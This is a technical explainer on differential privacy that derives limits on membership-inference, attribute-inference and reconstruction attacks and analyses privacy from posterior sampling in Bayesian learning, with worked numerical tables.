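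true positive rate (TPR) = P(B | x) and false positive rate (FPR) = P(B | y).

If the learner is (ε, δ)-private, the definition applied to B gives the first limit immediately:

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

The definition also holds with x and y swapped, and for the outputs outside B. That gives a second limit:

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ.

Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025), in *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy*, write the same two limits in terms of the adversary's errors. With FNR = 1 − TPR for the share of members that the attack misses, they become

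FNR + e^ε · FPR ≥ 1 − δ

FPR + e^ε · FNR ≥ 1 − δ.

Adding them gives (1 + e^ε)(FPR + FNR) ≥ 2(1 − δ). If x and y are equally likely to start with, the adversary's accuracy is 1 − (FPR + FNR)/2, so

accuracy ≤ (e^ε + δ) / (1 + e^ε).

With δ = 0 this is e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The table gives the limits for several values of ε.

| ε (with δ = 0) | Highest accuracy at even odds | Highest TPR when FPR is 0.1% |
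|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 1, an adversary who tolerates one false alarm per thousand non-members can detect at most 0.27% of members. At ε = 4, the limit on accuracy is close to 100%, but the limit on detections at that false-alarm rate is only 5.5%. At ε = 8, one of the levels in the backdoor experiment on film reviews, neither limit rules out any attack of practical interest.

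The 73% limit is the lowest that holds for every learner with ε = 1. Suppose each person's record is a yes or a no, and the learner publishes the true answer with probability 73.1% and the opposite answer with probability 26.9%. These probabilities differ by a factor of e, so the learner is private with ε = 1. An adversary who believes the published answer is right 73.1% of the time.

These limits also hold for attacks not yet invented, because anything the adversary computes from the output amounts to a choice of B. They carry over to the game of Yeom and colleagues, in which the dataset is random and the non-member is a fresh record. Showing the adversary a fresh record is equivalent to replacing a training record, retraining the model, and showing the adversary the record that was removed. Each round is therefore a test between neighbouring datasets, and averaging over rounds preserves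 the limits because they are linear in the two error rates. The game's advantage, TPR minus FPR, is then at most (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1), or 0.46 at ε = 1. Yeom and colleagues proved the weaker limit e^ε − 1, which is 1.72 at ε = 1 and therefore uninformative, since an advantage cannot exceed 1.

The value of δ barely affects an adversary's accuracy, but it matters a lot for the rare cases where the adversary can confidently detect that a record was used. Sarwate and colleagues point out that a learner trained on n records could publish one of them, chosen at random, in full and still satisfy the definition with δ = 1/n. With 10,000 records, δ would be 0.0001 and one person's data would be public. Analysts therefore usually choose δ far below 1/n.

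The guarantee also depends on which datasets count as neighbours. Some software reports ε for adding or removing a record instead of replacing one. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a reported ε of 1 guarantees only ε = 2 for replacements, and the accuracy limit rises from 73% to 88%.

### What an adversary can believe afterwards

Most adversaries don't start from even odds. Suppose an employer thinks there is a 1% chance that a job applicant is in a patient registry, and then sees a model trained on the registry. By Bayes' rule, the employer's new odds equal the old odds multiplied by

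P(output | applicant in the data) / P(output | applicant not in the data).

If the applicant is not in the data, somebody else is in that place, and the bottom probability is an average over everyone it might be. Under ε-privacy the top probability is within a factor e^ε of every term in that average, so the whole ratio lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε. A starting probability p can therefore rise to at most

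p · e^ε / (1 − p + p · e^ε).

The employer's initial probability of 1% can rise to at most 2.7% at ε = 1 and at most 36% at ε = 4. At ε = 1, it can fall no lower than 0.37%. Also at ε = 1, an adversary who starts at 50% can reach at most 73%, which equals the accuracy limit, and one who starts at 90% can reach at most 96%.

The last of these adversaries ends up almost certain, mostly because of what they already knew. Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy*, follow earlier work in arguing that the final belief alone is a poor measure of risk, and that the change from the starting belief shows what the release revealed. At ε = 1, a belief that starts at 1% can grow by a factor of up to 2.7, while one that starts at 90% can grow by a factor of only 1.07.

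The strongest attacks add the logarithm of the starting odds that a record was in the training data to a term for the evidence. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (Lassila, Östman and colleagues, 2025) derives such a rule, in which the evidence is how much better the model fits the target's record than comparable models do. Differential privacy with δ = 0 limits the evidence from any output to between −ε and ε, whatever the adversary's starting odds.

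When δ is positive, the ratio can go beyond e^ε on rare outputs. Sørensen and colleagues prove that for any ε′ larger than ε, the ratio for two neighbouring datasets stays between e^(−ε′) and e^(ε′) except with probability at most

δ · (1 + e^(−ε′)) / (1 − e^(ε − ε′)).

With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and ε′ = 1.1, this is 0.00014. The employer's 1% then rises to at most 2.9%, except in about one release in seven thousand. In their simulations with normal noise, failures were several orders of magnitude rarer than the theoretical limit, so the formula is very cautious, at least for that kind of noise.

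### How noise hides a small shift

Changing one of the 10,000 records moved the parameters learned by penalised training by at most 0.02. As with the clipped mean, an adversary could detect even a tiny shift if the analyst published the exact result.

Now suppose the analyst adds independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.02 to every parameter. The possible outputs form two clouds whose centres are at most 0.02 apart. In directions at right angles to the line between the centres, the noise is the same for both datasets and carries no information. Along that line, the adversary has to tell apart two normal distributions whose means are one standard deviation apart. This is Gaussian differential privacy with μ = 1. The general rule, which Dong, Roth and Su (2019) prove in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, is

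μ = sensitivity / standard deviation of the noise.

To find the best attack, measure the output's position t along the line in standard deviations, with y's centre at 0 and x's at μ. The log of the ratio between the two densities is μt − μ²/2. It rises steadily with t, so the best attack is to answer "member" whenever t exceeds some cut-off. A cut-off halfway between the centres gives the highest accuracy at even odds:

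accuracy = Φ(μ/2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

For μ = 1 this is 69%. To keep false positives at 0.1%, the cut-off must be 3.09 standard deviations above y's centre, which is 2.09 above x's centre. Only 1.8% of the outputs from x fall beyond it.

| Noise added to hide a shift of 0.02 | μ | Best accuracy at even odds | Best TPR when FPR is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
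| 0.04 | 0.5 | 60% | 0.5% |
| 0.02 | 1 | 69% | 1.8% |
| 0.01 | 2 | 84% | 14% |
| 0.0067 | 3 | 93% | 46% |

Dong and colleagues call μ = 0.5 reasonably private, μ = 1 borderline and μ = 3 basically non-private.

The loss of accuracy can be small. In the spam filter, a message's score is θ·a with a of length at most 1, so the noise in any given score has a standard deviation of at most 0.02, however many parameters there are. A message that scores 0.5 will almost certainly keep its classification. The noise may reclassify messages that score within a few hundredths of zero, but replacing a single training record could have reclassified those too.

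*A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) notes that normal noise is not differentially private for any finite ε with δ = 0. This is because μt − μ²/2 grows without limit as t grows, so a very rare output can be overwhelming evidence. Analysts therefore report a pair, and for μ = 1 one valid pair is ε = 4.4 with δ = 0.00001. From that pair alone, the formulas above would allow an accuracy of 98.8% and a true positive rate of 8.1% at 0.1% false positives. The real figures for this learner are 69% and 1.8%. Anyone judging a model with a reported ε of 4 should therefore ask what kind of noise the training used, because the worst case for that ε may greatly overstate the actual risk.

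Noise protects less when the analyst releases more. If the analyst publishes nine copies of the parameters, each with fresh noise, the adversary can average them, which cuts the noise to a third and raises μ from 1 to 3. The same arithmetic explains how adversaries could detect participants from smooth statistics in the genetic studies. If a study releases 10,000 allele frequencies, each with enough noise for μ = 0.02, an adversary who uses only one of them can guess membership with at most 50.4% accuracy. But if a person shifts all of them by the full sensitivity, combining them gives μ = √10,000 × 0.02 = 2, and the accuracy can reach 84%.

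### What stability gives without noise

Noise costs accuracy, so it would be convenient if low sensitivity were enough by itself. Learning theorists often express low sensitivity through the loss. A learner has uniform stability β if replacing one training record changes the loss on any example z by at most β:

|ℓ(f(x), z) − ℓ(f(y), z)| ≤ β for all neighbouring x and y and every z.

Penalised training has this property. Changing one record moves the parameters by at most 2L/(λn), and the loss changes by at most L times that distance, so β = 2L²/(λn), which is 0.02 in the running example.

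A simple attack uses the fact that models usually fit their training records better than new ones. Yeom and colleagues analysed a version for losses between 0 and B, in which the adversary answers "non-member" with probability ℓ/B. This is the same as drawing a threshold at random between 0 and B and answering "non-member" if the loss is above it. The advantage then follows in one line:

advantage = (average loss on fresh records − average loss on training records) / B.

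By the swapping argument from the membership game, the difference between the two averages equals the average change in a record's loss when that record is replaced. Uniform stability keeps this change below β. In the example, with B = 1, the attack's advantage is at most 0.02.

But this result applies to a threshold drawn at random, and a good adversary would choose the threshold. Suppose the loss is exactly 0.48 on every training record and exactly 0.50 on every new one. A random threshold falls between the two values 2% of the time, so the advantage is 0.02, but an adversary who sets the threshold at 0.49 is always right. The definition of uniform stability with β = 0.02 allows this case.

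In *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models*, Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues (2025) close this gap with an extra assumption and extend the result to other scores. Their adversary may threshold any attack score that is Lipschitz in the loss, meaning the score changes by at most Lₛ times the change in the loss. They also assume that the density of the scores never exceeds some number Q.

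The argument is short. Replacing the target's record changes its score by at most Lₛβ, so the adversary's answer can only change if the score lies within Lₛβ of the threshold. Scores fall in a strip of that width with probability at most Q·Lₛβ, and so

advantage ≤ Q · Lₛ · β.

Sebag and colleagues have an extra factor of 2, and they define β by removing a record instead of replacing one. If losses spread evenly between 0 and 1, then Q = 1 and an adversary who thresholds the loss has an advantage of at most 0.02 at any threshold. If the losses cluster so that their density reaches 50, the bound is 1, which is no guarantee. This can easily happen, because a well-trained classifier has losses near zero on most records.

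Sebag and colleagues use the bound to explain why diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, leaked more in their tests than generative adversarial networks (GANs) with the same ε. This part of the argument is weaker, because a higher upper limit on leakage doesn't prove that leakage is higher. Their stability estimate for DP-SGD also assumes that two training runs take identical steps whenever the replaced record is absent from the batch. This is false once the runs' parameters differ, because the other records' gradients then differ too.

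### A stable learner that reveals its training data

Stability can't limit every attack, as the tampered image classifiers of Yeom and colleagues show. Their theorem covers any learner that is stable on average. The construction needs a secret key, which the altered learner shares with a partner, and two functions that depend on the key and whose values look random to everyone else:

- F turns a record's features into a secret query, which is a point that looks like random features.
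- G assigns a secret answer to each such query.

The altered learner trains as usual, and the resulting model behaves normally except that it gives the secret answer to the secret query of every training record. To test whether a person's record was in the training data, the partner computes the record's secret query, sends it to the model and checks whether the reply is the secret answer.

With yes-or-no labels, an ordinary model would give the right secret answer half the time by chance, so the partner uses several keys. With ten keys, an ordinary model matches all the answers by chance with probability 1/1,024, so the advantage is about 0.999. The loss of stability is at most k·n·B/2^d for k keys, n records and d-bit features, plus the small chance of drawing the same record twice. With ten keys, 10,000 records, 64-bit features and B = 1, the first term is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

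Both results hold because the theorem averages stability over records from the population, which almost never coincide with a secret query, while the attack uses only those queries. At any secret query, replacing the matching training record can change the loss by as much as B, so the altered learner is not uniformly stable.

Uniform stability would rule out this construction, but not a slightly altered one. Suppose predictions lie between 0 and 1, and the loss changes by at most as much as the prediction does. The altered learner rounds every prediction to three decimal places and adds 0.0001 at the secret queries of its training records. The partner reads the fourth decimal place, which is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. Rounding can push two predictions apart by at most another 0.001 and the mark by 0.0001, so β rises from 0.02 to no more than 0.0211. The learner is still uniformly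 stable but reveals everyone's membership. This doesn't contradict the bound for thresholds, because the fourth decimal place of a prediction isn't a Lipschitz function of the loss. Normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 on each answer would hide the mark, at least until the partner had asked the same question tens of thousands of times.

An honest learner has no secret key, but its exact outputs can accidentally carry the same kind of information. Uniform stability limits how much one record can affect those outputs, and noise determines whether an adversary can detect the effect.

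### Stability and the measurement of attacks

Stability also helps people who test how well attacks work. A rigorous test trains hundreds or thousands of models, with and without each target record, which takes too much compute for large models. A faster method trains one model and flips a coin for each of n test records to decide whether to include it in the training data. Because all n choices affect the same model, the results for different records are not independent.

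Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, proved that the method that needs less computation still works for attacks on the loss if the learner is stable enough. The error in the measured advantage is of order 1/√n from chance, plus √n times the learner's stability constants. In the running example, with β = 0.02 and 1,000 test records, √n·β is 0.63, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful. With a million training records, β falls to 0.0002, and √n·β is only 0.02 even with 10,000 test records.

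The privacy limits derived above can also help reveal a flawed evaluation. Evaluators often can't randomly choose which records to train on, because somebody else has already trained the model, so they compare known members with non-members from another source. In the same paper, Even and colleagues simulated this with DP-SGD, drawing the non-members from a shifted distribution. The attack appeared to do better than the (ε, δ) guarantee permits because it was partly detecting the difference between the two sources. Giving more weight to non-members that resembled members brought the result back below the limit. So if a measured attack beats a proved limit, the evaluator should suspect the comparison, or a bug in the private training, before doubting the theorem.

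### Patterns in the population

These limits apply to the difference that one record makes, not to what an adversary can learn about a person from patterns that hold for everybody. Yeom and colleagues study attacks that infer a patient's genotype from a medical model and part of the patient's record. Suppose such an attack is right for 80% of people outside the training data, because the gene affects the other measurements. It will also be right for about 80% of people in the training data, and a patient can't avoid it by staying out of the study.

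Yeom and colleagues therefore count only the extra success on members. They show that this extra success gives the adversary a membership attack, which is to answer "member" whenever the guessed genotype is correct, so the limits on TPR and FPR apply. If success on non-members is 80%, success on members can be at most 81.9% at ε = 0.1 and 92.6% at ε = 1. Whether the 80% success that is possible without a person's record violates their privacy depends on what privacy means, and reducing ε doesn't resolve that question.

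### Groups of related records

The limits are weaker for a group of records than for one. For k records, ε becomes kε, and Dong and colleagues prove that μ becomes kμ. If one person wrote ten of the messages in a spam filter's training data and μ is 0.5 for each message, then μ is 5 for the person. An adversary's best accuracy rises from 60% for one message to 99.4% for all ten. The analyst can prevent this by treating two datasets as neighbours when they differ in all of one person's messages, but that raises the sensitivity tenfold and requires ten times the noise.

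Different people's records can also be linked. The limit on the employer's belief assumes that the applicant's presence in the registry is independent of anyone else's. If the applicant belongs to a household of four who always enrol together, the registries with and without the applicant differ in four records, and with ε = 1 the odds can change by a factor of e⁴. The employer's belief can then rise from 1% to 36%, whereas the formula for one record gave 2.7%.

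### From recognising records to reconstructing them

In a reconstruction attack, the adversary has to produce a training record instead of checking a given one. Differential privacy limits this too. If a record has M equally likely values and the adversary knows all the other records, the chance of naming the right value after seeing the output is at most

e^ε / (e^ε + M − 1).

An adversary guessing a four-digit PIN, with M = 10,000 equally likely values, has a 0.01% chance of being right before the release. After the release, the chance is at most 0.027% at ε = 1, but it can reach 23% at ε = 8.

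Without such a guarantee, an adversary can use good membership inference to reconstruct training records. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (Levi and Dagan, 2026) proves this for any learner, in a game where the adversary designs the data distribution. The adversary first draws a list of M = n²/γ candidate records, where γ is a small failure probability. The learner trains on n records drawn at random from this list. The adversary then runs a membership test on every candidate and outputs the ones it flags.

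Suppose n = 100 and γ = 0.01, so there are a million candidates, enough that the same one rarely enters the training data twice. The theorem requires a false positive rate of order γ²/n², which here is one in a hundred million. Over a million candidates this produces 0.01 false positives on average, so the output almost certainly contains only real training records. If the test detects half of all members, the adversary recovers about 50 of the 100 records.

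The attack works only if its false positive rate is tiny. At ε = 4, a test with a 0.1% false positive rate would flag about 1,000 non-members and at most five or six members. An attacker could detect half the members at a false positive rate of one in a hundred million only if the learner's ε were at least 17.7 (with δ = 0). Private learners with a moderate ε are therefore safe from this attack, because their guarantee limits TPR at very low FPR.

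Levi and Dagan then consider convex learning problems in which the learner must do well on every possible distribution, using about as few records as possible. They show that when the data have vastly more dimensions than there are records, every such learner has some distribution on which an efficient adversary can recover a constant fraction of the training records. The adversary in this proof picks a distribution to suit the learner and knows that distribution's exact parameters, although Levi and Dagan show that being able to sample from it is enough. The result therefore doesn't mean that ordinary models leak a constant fraction of their training data.

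The theorem shows a limit on what stability can guarantee. Penalised training with a suitable penalty meets the accuracy requirement and is uniformly stable, with a β that shrinks as the number of records grows, yet the theorem still applies to it. A differentially private learner would avoid the theorem only by giving up the accuracy, because the number of records it needs grows with the number of dimensions.

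## Bayesian learning when the likelihood is Lipschitz in the data

The private learners described so far compute a result and then add noise to it. A Bayesian learner can instead publish a random draw from its posterior. How well that draw hides a record depends on how much one record can change the posterior.

The learner needs a prior ξ and a model that assigns each parameter θ a probability p_θ(x) of producing the dataset x. Viewed as a function of θ, this probability is the likelihood. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, which gives a set B of parameters the probability

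ξ(B | x) = ∫_B p_θ(x) dξ(θ) / φ(x), where φ(x) = ∫ p_θ(x) dξ(θ).

The top integral averages the likelihood over the parameters in B, weighted by the prior. The bottom integral, φ(x), does the same over all parameters and is the normalising constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Once the analyst has fixed the prior and the model, Bayes' rule is a learning map that takes in a dataset and returns a distribution over the parameters. Posterior sampling releases one or more random draws from that distribution.

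Suppose ten people answer a yes-or-no survey question, and the analyst thinks the true rate of yes answers is either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal prior probability. If six people say yes and four say no, the posterior probability of 0.7 is 84.5%. If one of the yes answers had been a no, it would be 50%. A single posterior draw of 0.7 is therefore slight evidence for the first dataset, since the second would produce the same draw half the time.

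### A Lipschitz constant for each parameter

To limit the effect of one record, Dimitrakakis and colleagues hold the parameter fixed and ask how fast the log of the likelihood can change with the data. The Lipschitz constant of θ is the smallest number L(θ) for which

|ln p_θ(x) − ln p_θ(y)| ≤ L(θ) · ρ(x, y) for all datasets x and y.

In the survey, changing one yes to a no replaces a factor θ in the likelihood with 1 − θ. If ρ counts changed records, then L(θ) = |ln(θ/(1 − θ))|. This is 0 at θ = 0.5, about 0.85 at 0.3 or 0.7, and 2.2 at 0.1 or 0.9. It is infinite at θ = 0, because any dataset containing a yes is then impossible.

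Their main condition requires one finite L such that L(θ) ≤ L for every parameter θ the prior allows. If the records are independent given θ, the log-likelihood is a sum with one term per record, and replacing a record changes only its own term. It is therefore enough to check a single record, and L doesn't depend on the number of records n.

### Why the posterior changes by at most 2L

Let x and y be any two datasets, and write ρ for the distance between them. The uniform condition gives, for every θ,

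p_θ(x) ≤ e^(Lρ) · p_θ(y).

Averaging both sides over the prior gives the same inequality for the normalising constants:

φ(x) ≤ e^(Lρ) · φ(y).

Both inequalities also hold with x and y swapped. For privacy, take any set B of parameters. Its posterior probability under x has a top integral at most e^(Lρ) times the one under y, and a normalising constant at least e^(−Lρ) times the one under y. Therefore

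ξ(B | x) ≤ [e^(Lρ) · ∫_B p_θ(y) dξ(θ)] / [e^(−Lρ) · φ(y)] = e^(2Lρ) · ξ(B | y).

If ρ counts changed records, a single draw from the posterior is differentially private with ε = 2L and δ = 0. One L comes from the likelihood and the other from the normalising constant.

The robustness result uses the same two inequalities. The log of the ratio between the two posteriors at θ is ln(p_θ(x)/p_θ(y)) + ln(φ(y)/φ(x)), and the KL divergence is the average of this under the posterior for x. Each term is at most Lρ, so

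KL( ξ(· | x) ‖ ξ(· | y) ) ≤ 2Lρ.

Replacing k records therefore changes the posterior by at most 2Lk in KL divergence. Neither result requires any other assumption about the prior, though the prior determines which values of θ must satisfy the condition.

The two factors of e^L can occur together. In the two-rate survey, e^(2L) is (7/3)², or 5.44. If all ten people say yes, a draw returns 0.3 with probability 0.00021. If one of them says no instead, the probability is 0.00114, 5.44 times higher. So the factor of 2 in the exponent is necessary, although this nearly worst case involves an output that almost never occurs.

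Wang, Fienberg and Smola (2015), in *Privacy for Free*, proved that one draw has ε = 4B if every record's log-likelihood lies between −B and B. The log-likelihoods of two records then differ by at most 2B, so this is the same theorem with L = 2B. The 4B bound can be larger than necessary because it limits the log-likelihoods themselves instead of their differences. With rates of 0.3 and 0.7, B is 1.2 and 4B is 4.8, but setting L to the actual difference gives 2L = 1.69. *On the Theory and Practice of Privacy-Preserving Bayesian Data Analysis* (2016) limits the difference directly and also gets 2L.

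### A coin with a bounded rate

Now suppose the rate can take any value between a and 1 − a, as for a coin that may be biased, but not too heavily. L(θ) is largest at the ends of this range, so 2L = 2 ln((1 − a)/a).

| Lowest rate allowed, a | 2L | Largest factor, e^(2L) | Highest accuracy of an adversary at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.69 | 5.4 | 84.5% |
| 0.1 | 4.39 | 81 | 98.8% |
| 0.01 | 9.19 | 9,801 | 99.99% |
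| 0 | infinite | none | 100% |

To reach a chosen ε, an analyst can set a = 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)). For ε = 1, the prior has to exclude every rate below 0.378 or above 0.622. If the true rate is 0.2, the posterior concentrates near 0.378, and more data will not correct the error.

With a = 0, the guarantee disappears. Suppose the analyst uses the uniform prior on rates from 0 to 1, a standard choice, and has 100 answers. If all of them are no, a draw falls below 0.0001 with probability 1%. If one is a yes, it does so with probability 0.005%. An adversary who knows that the other 99 answers are no, and starts with even odds on the last one, has odds of 200 to 1 that it is also a no after seeing such a draw. Lower draws give stronger evidence, with no upper limit. Dimitrakakis and colleagues also study a weaker condition, under which the prior may allow sensitive parameters as long as it gives them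 little probability.

The guarantee doesn't improve with more data, although in practice the protection usually does. With 10,000 answers, half of them yes, and a = 0.3, the posterior is close to a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.005. Replacing one answer moves its centre by 0.0001, or 0.02 standard deviations, so one draw is enough to tell the two posteriors apart with an accuracy of at most 50.4%. The theorem's bound is still 84.5%, because it must hold for every dataset, including those where all the answers are yes.

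The robustness bound is loose in the same way. Replacing 100 of the no answers with yes moves the centre of the posterior by 0.01, or two standard deviations. This is a KL divergence of about 2, while the theorem's bound is 169. Someone worried about outliers would probably care more about the 0.01 error than about either KL figure. KL divergence measures the change relative to the width of the posterior, which shrinks as data accumulate, so a shift that hardly matters in practice can have a large KL divergence.

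For a problem this simple, adding noise is more accurate than sampling from the posterior. With ε = 1.69, Laplace noise on the share of yes answers would average 0.00006 in size, while a posterior draw adds an average error of 0.004, over sixty times as much. Posterior sampling is more useful when there is no obvious statistic to add noise to, or when the analyst needs a complete model.

### Which distance between datasets

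Whether the condition holds depends on the choice of ρ. For example, if waiting times follow an exponential distribution, p_θ(x) = θe^(−θx), the log-likelihoods of two times x and y differ by θ·|x − y|. The Lipschitz constant is therefore θ if ρ is the difference in minutes. If ρ counts changed records, no finite constant works, because a replacement time can be arbitrarily long. An ordinary privacy guarantee also requires a limit on the times. If no time exceeds 10 minutes and the prior allows rates up to 0.2 per minute, neighbouring datasets are at most 10 minutes apart, and ε = 2 × 0.2 × 10 = 4.

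Wang and colleagues suggest getting such a limit by removing very large records or giving them less weight, and note that this also helps against outliers. The limit has to be chosen without using the data, because if the analyst sets it at the largest time observed, one record can change it.

The distance can also be the difference between summaries of the two datasets, ρ(x, y) = |τ(x) − τ(y)|, where τ might be the number of yes answers. The likelihood in the coin example is Lipschitz under this distance, with the same L as before. The datasets yes-yes-no-no and no-no-yes-yes are at distance 0, and their posteriors are identical. If ρ counts changed records instead, they are at distance 4, and the theorem only guarantees that posterior probabilities differ by at most a factor of e^(8L).

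But τ can't leave out information that the model uses. If τ counted only the yes answers in the first half of the survey, two datasets could be at distance 0 and have different likelihoods. No L would then satisfy the Lipschitz condition, which requires datasets at distance 0 to have equal likelihoods. Dimitrakakis and colleagues therefore point out that τ must be a sufficient statistic, a summary that contains everything the data reveal about θ. Privacy alone requires a slightly weaker condition, that datasets with equal summaries have equal posteriors under the chosen prior.

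### How far the condition is necessary

The uniform condition guarantees privacy, but a learner can be private without it. Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove a partial converse. If the posterior is private with ε = 2L, then for each pair x and y at least one of these must hold:

ln( p_θ(x)/p_θ(y) ) ≤ Lρ for every θ, or ln( φ(y)/φ(x) ) ≤ Lρ.

The proof is by contradiction. If both failed, some θ would make both logs larger than Lρ, so their sum, the log of the ratio between the posteriors, would be larger than 2Lρ.

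The uniform condition can overstate ε, as we can see by letting the coin's rate θ range from 0.5 to 0.9. The condition holds with L = ln 9, or about 2.2, which gives ε = 4.39. But turning a no into a yes changes the log-likelihood by ln(θ/(1 − θ)), which now lies between 0 and 2.2. Zhou and Liu (2026) show in *On Inherent Privacy of Posterior Sampling* that ε only needs to be as large as the width of this range, because the normalising constant cancels any shift common to all parameters. So the true ε is 2.2, half of what the uniform condition gives. Zhou and Liu also derive sharper bounds in Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL divergence as a limiting case.

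The second inequality alone does not guarantee privacy. With a uniform prior on all rates from 0 to 1, replacing one of n answers changes φ by at most a factor of n. The second inequality therefore holds with L = ln n, but one draw has no finite ε, as the example of 100 answers showed.

### One draw or many

Dimitrakakis and colleagues propose drawing N parameters once and answering every later query from this fixed set. Given the data, the draws are independent, so the probability factors multiply and the whole set is private with ε = 2LN. Further queries cause no additional privacy loss, because an adversary can learn no more from the answers than from the draws. A late preprint of this work, *Bayesian Differential Privacy through Posterior Sampling* (Dimitrakakis, Nelson and colleagues, 2016), omits the factor N from the corollary about this method but includes it elsewhere. The journal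 version corrects this.

Averaging more draws gives a more accurate answer because the average is closer to the centre of the posterior. In large samples, a single draw has two errors of equal size: the distance from the truth to the centre of the posterior, and from that centre to the draw. Wang and colleagues conclude that one draw has twice the variance of the best estimator. Averaging N draws reduces only the second error, so the variance is 1 + 1/N times the best possible. The table uses the 10,000 answers again, with a = 0.3.

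| Draws, N | ε = 2LN | Typical error of the average | Highest accuracy of an adversary at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.69 | 0.0071 | 84.5% |
| 4 | 6.8 | 0.0056 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 16.9 | 0.0052 | above 99.99% |

Three extra draws reduce the error by about a fifth but make the guarantee almost worthless. If the analyst needs only one number, one draw is usually better.

The answer to some queries is a decision instead of a number. Suppose the user's utility, a score for how good a response is, lies between 0 and 1. The learner estimates the utility of each response by averaging over the N draws. With 100 draws, the estimate for any one response is within 0.14 of its true average over the posterior, with 95% confidence. Dimitrakakis and colleagues conclude that the response that scores best on the draws is within twice that distance of the best one. Their proof applies the 0.14 bound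 to all responses at once, but the bound holds only for one response at a time. Making it hold for 100 responses at once raises the distance from the best response from 0.27 to 0.41. The privacy parameter for 100 draws is ε = 169 at a = 0.3 in both cases.

An analyst can also lower ε without excluding more rates. Wang and colleagues raise the likelihood to a power w below 1, which flattens the posterior and multiplies L by w. To get ε = 1 with a = 0.1, w has to be 0.23, so each record has about a quarter of its usual weight. With 10,000 answers and a true rate of 0.2, the typical error of a draw is then 0.009, compared with 0.18 when the prior is narrowed to reach the same ε.

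This procedure is an instance of the exponential mechanism, which picks outputs at random and makes those with a higher score, here the log-likelihood, exponentially more likely. At a fixed total ε, the number of draws hardly affects accuracy. The average of ten draws from a posterior flattened ten times as much is as accurate as one draw without the extra flattening, at least for large datasets.

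All of this assumes exact draws from the posterior, but software usually produces approximate draws by running a random process that converges towards it. If the output distribution is within total variation distance η of the posterior on every dataset, the guarantee still holds with δ = (1 + e^ε)·η. With ε = 1.69 and η of one in a million, δ is about 0.000006. Analysts rarely know η, and stopping the process too early could leave the output far from private.

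### How many draws an adversary needs

An adversary who sees enough draws can reconstruct the posterior and compare it with the posteriors that x and y would give. Dimitrakakis and colleagues bound the number of draws this takes. They state that the adversary can tell x from y with probability 1 − β if

ρ(x, y) ≥ (3/(4LN)) · ln(1/β).

The proof instead shows that this inequality is necessary for the adversary's method to work. With N draws, the adversary's estimate of the posterior has an error of up to √((3/N)·ln(1/β)), so the method needs the two posteriors to be at least that far apart in L1 distance (the sum of absolute differences in probability, or twice the total variation distance). By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most the square root of twice the KL divergence, and the KL divergence is at most 2Lρ. Combining these bounds gives the inequality above.

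The condition can't be sufficient. If the prior puts all its probability on a rate of 0.3, the posterior is the same for every dataset, so nobody can distinguish two datasets from any number of draws. Yet L is 0.85, and the formula with β = 0.05 would predict success after three draws.

Read as a necessary condition, the result implies that an adversary needs more draws from the posterior when L is small. At L = 0.01, which restricts the rate to between 0.4975 and 0.5025, the adversary needs at least 225 draws to tell neighbouring datasets apart with 95% confidence. This limit covers only adversaries who estimate the posterior by sorting draws into a few categories, and at 95% confidence the proof allows only two, such as "above 0.5" and "below 0.5".

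The privacy guarantee limits every adversary. To be right 95% of the time at even odds, an adversary needs 2LN to be at least ln 19 ≈ 2.94, which takes 148 draws at L = 0.01. For small L, a sharper bound on KL divergence gives a much stronger limit. If no probability differs by more than a factor e^ε between two distributions, their KL divergence is at most ε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). With ε = 2L = 0.02, that is 0.0002 per draw, compared with 0.02 from the robustness theorem. KL divergence adds up over independent draws, and the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the total. An adversary who is right 95% of the time needs a total variation distance of at least 0.9, so at least 8,100 draws. For small L, halving L therefore makes this minimum about four times as large.

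### Networks of variables

Real records usually have many fields that depend on each other. A Bayesian network describes such a record as variables with arrows between them. The probability of each variable depends only on its parents, the variables with arrows into it. In a simple spam filter, the label (spam or not) is the parent, and each word is a child that appears with one probability in spam and another in ordinary mail. The likelihood of a record is the product of its variables' conditional probabilities.

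Suppose every conditional probability that the prior allows is at least p_min. Changing one variable affects its own factor in the likelihood and the factor of each of its children, and each factor's logarithm can change by at most ln(1/p_min). Dimitrakakis and colleagues therefore measure distance by counting the changed variables, with each weighted by one plus its number of children. The log-likelihood is then Lipschitz in this distance with constant L = ln(1/p_min).

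For example, suppose a Markov chain, in which each state depends only on the one before it, models one person's movements between places. Changing one place alters the step into it and the step out of it, so the weight is 2 and ε = 4 ln(1/p_min), where p_min is the lowest probability a step can have. If p_min is 0.1, ε is 9.2. This protects only one stop on the route, and protecting a whole route of a hundred steps would raise ε to about 460.

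The same difference arises in tables. Dimitrakakis and colleagues say their result gives ordinary differential privacy with an ε that depends on the largest weight of any variable. That is right if neighbouring datasets differ in one variable of one record. If a whole record can change, all its factors can change, and ε can be up to 2K·ln(1/p_min) for a record with K variables. With seventeen independent yes-or-no variables, the largest weight is 1, but ε for replacing a record can be seventeen times what that weight suggests.

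Some of the same researchers tested posterior sampling on a classifier of this kind, with one label and 16 yes-or-no features. They generated 1,000 synthetic examples, trained on 50 of them, and repeated the experiment 100 times. For comparison, they added Laplace noise to the counts from which the classifier computes its posterior. At small ε, posterior sampling did badly, because the limits on the probabilities made the posterior it sampled from a poor approximation to the true one. Above a certain ε, it did better than adding noise to the counts.

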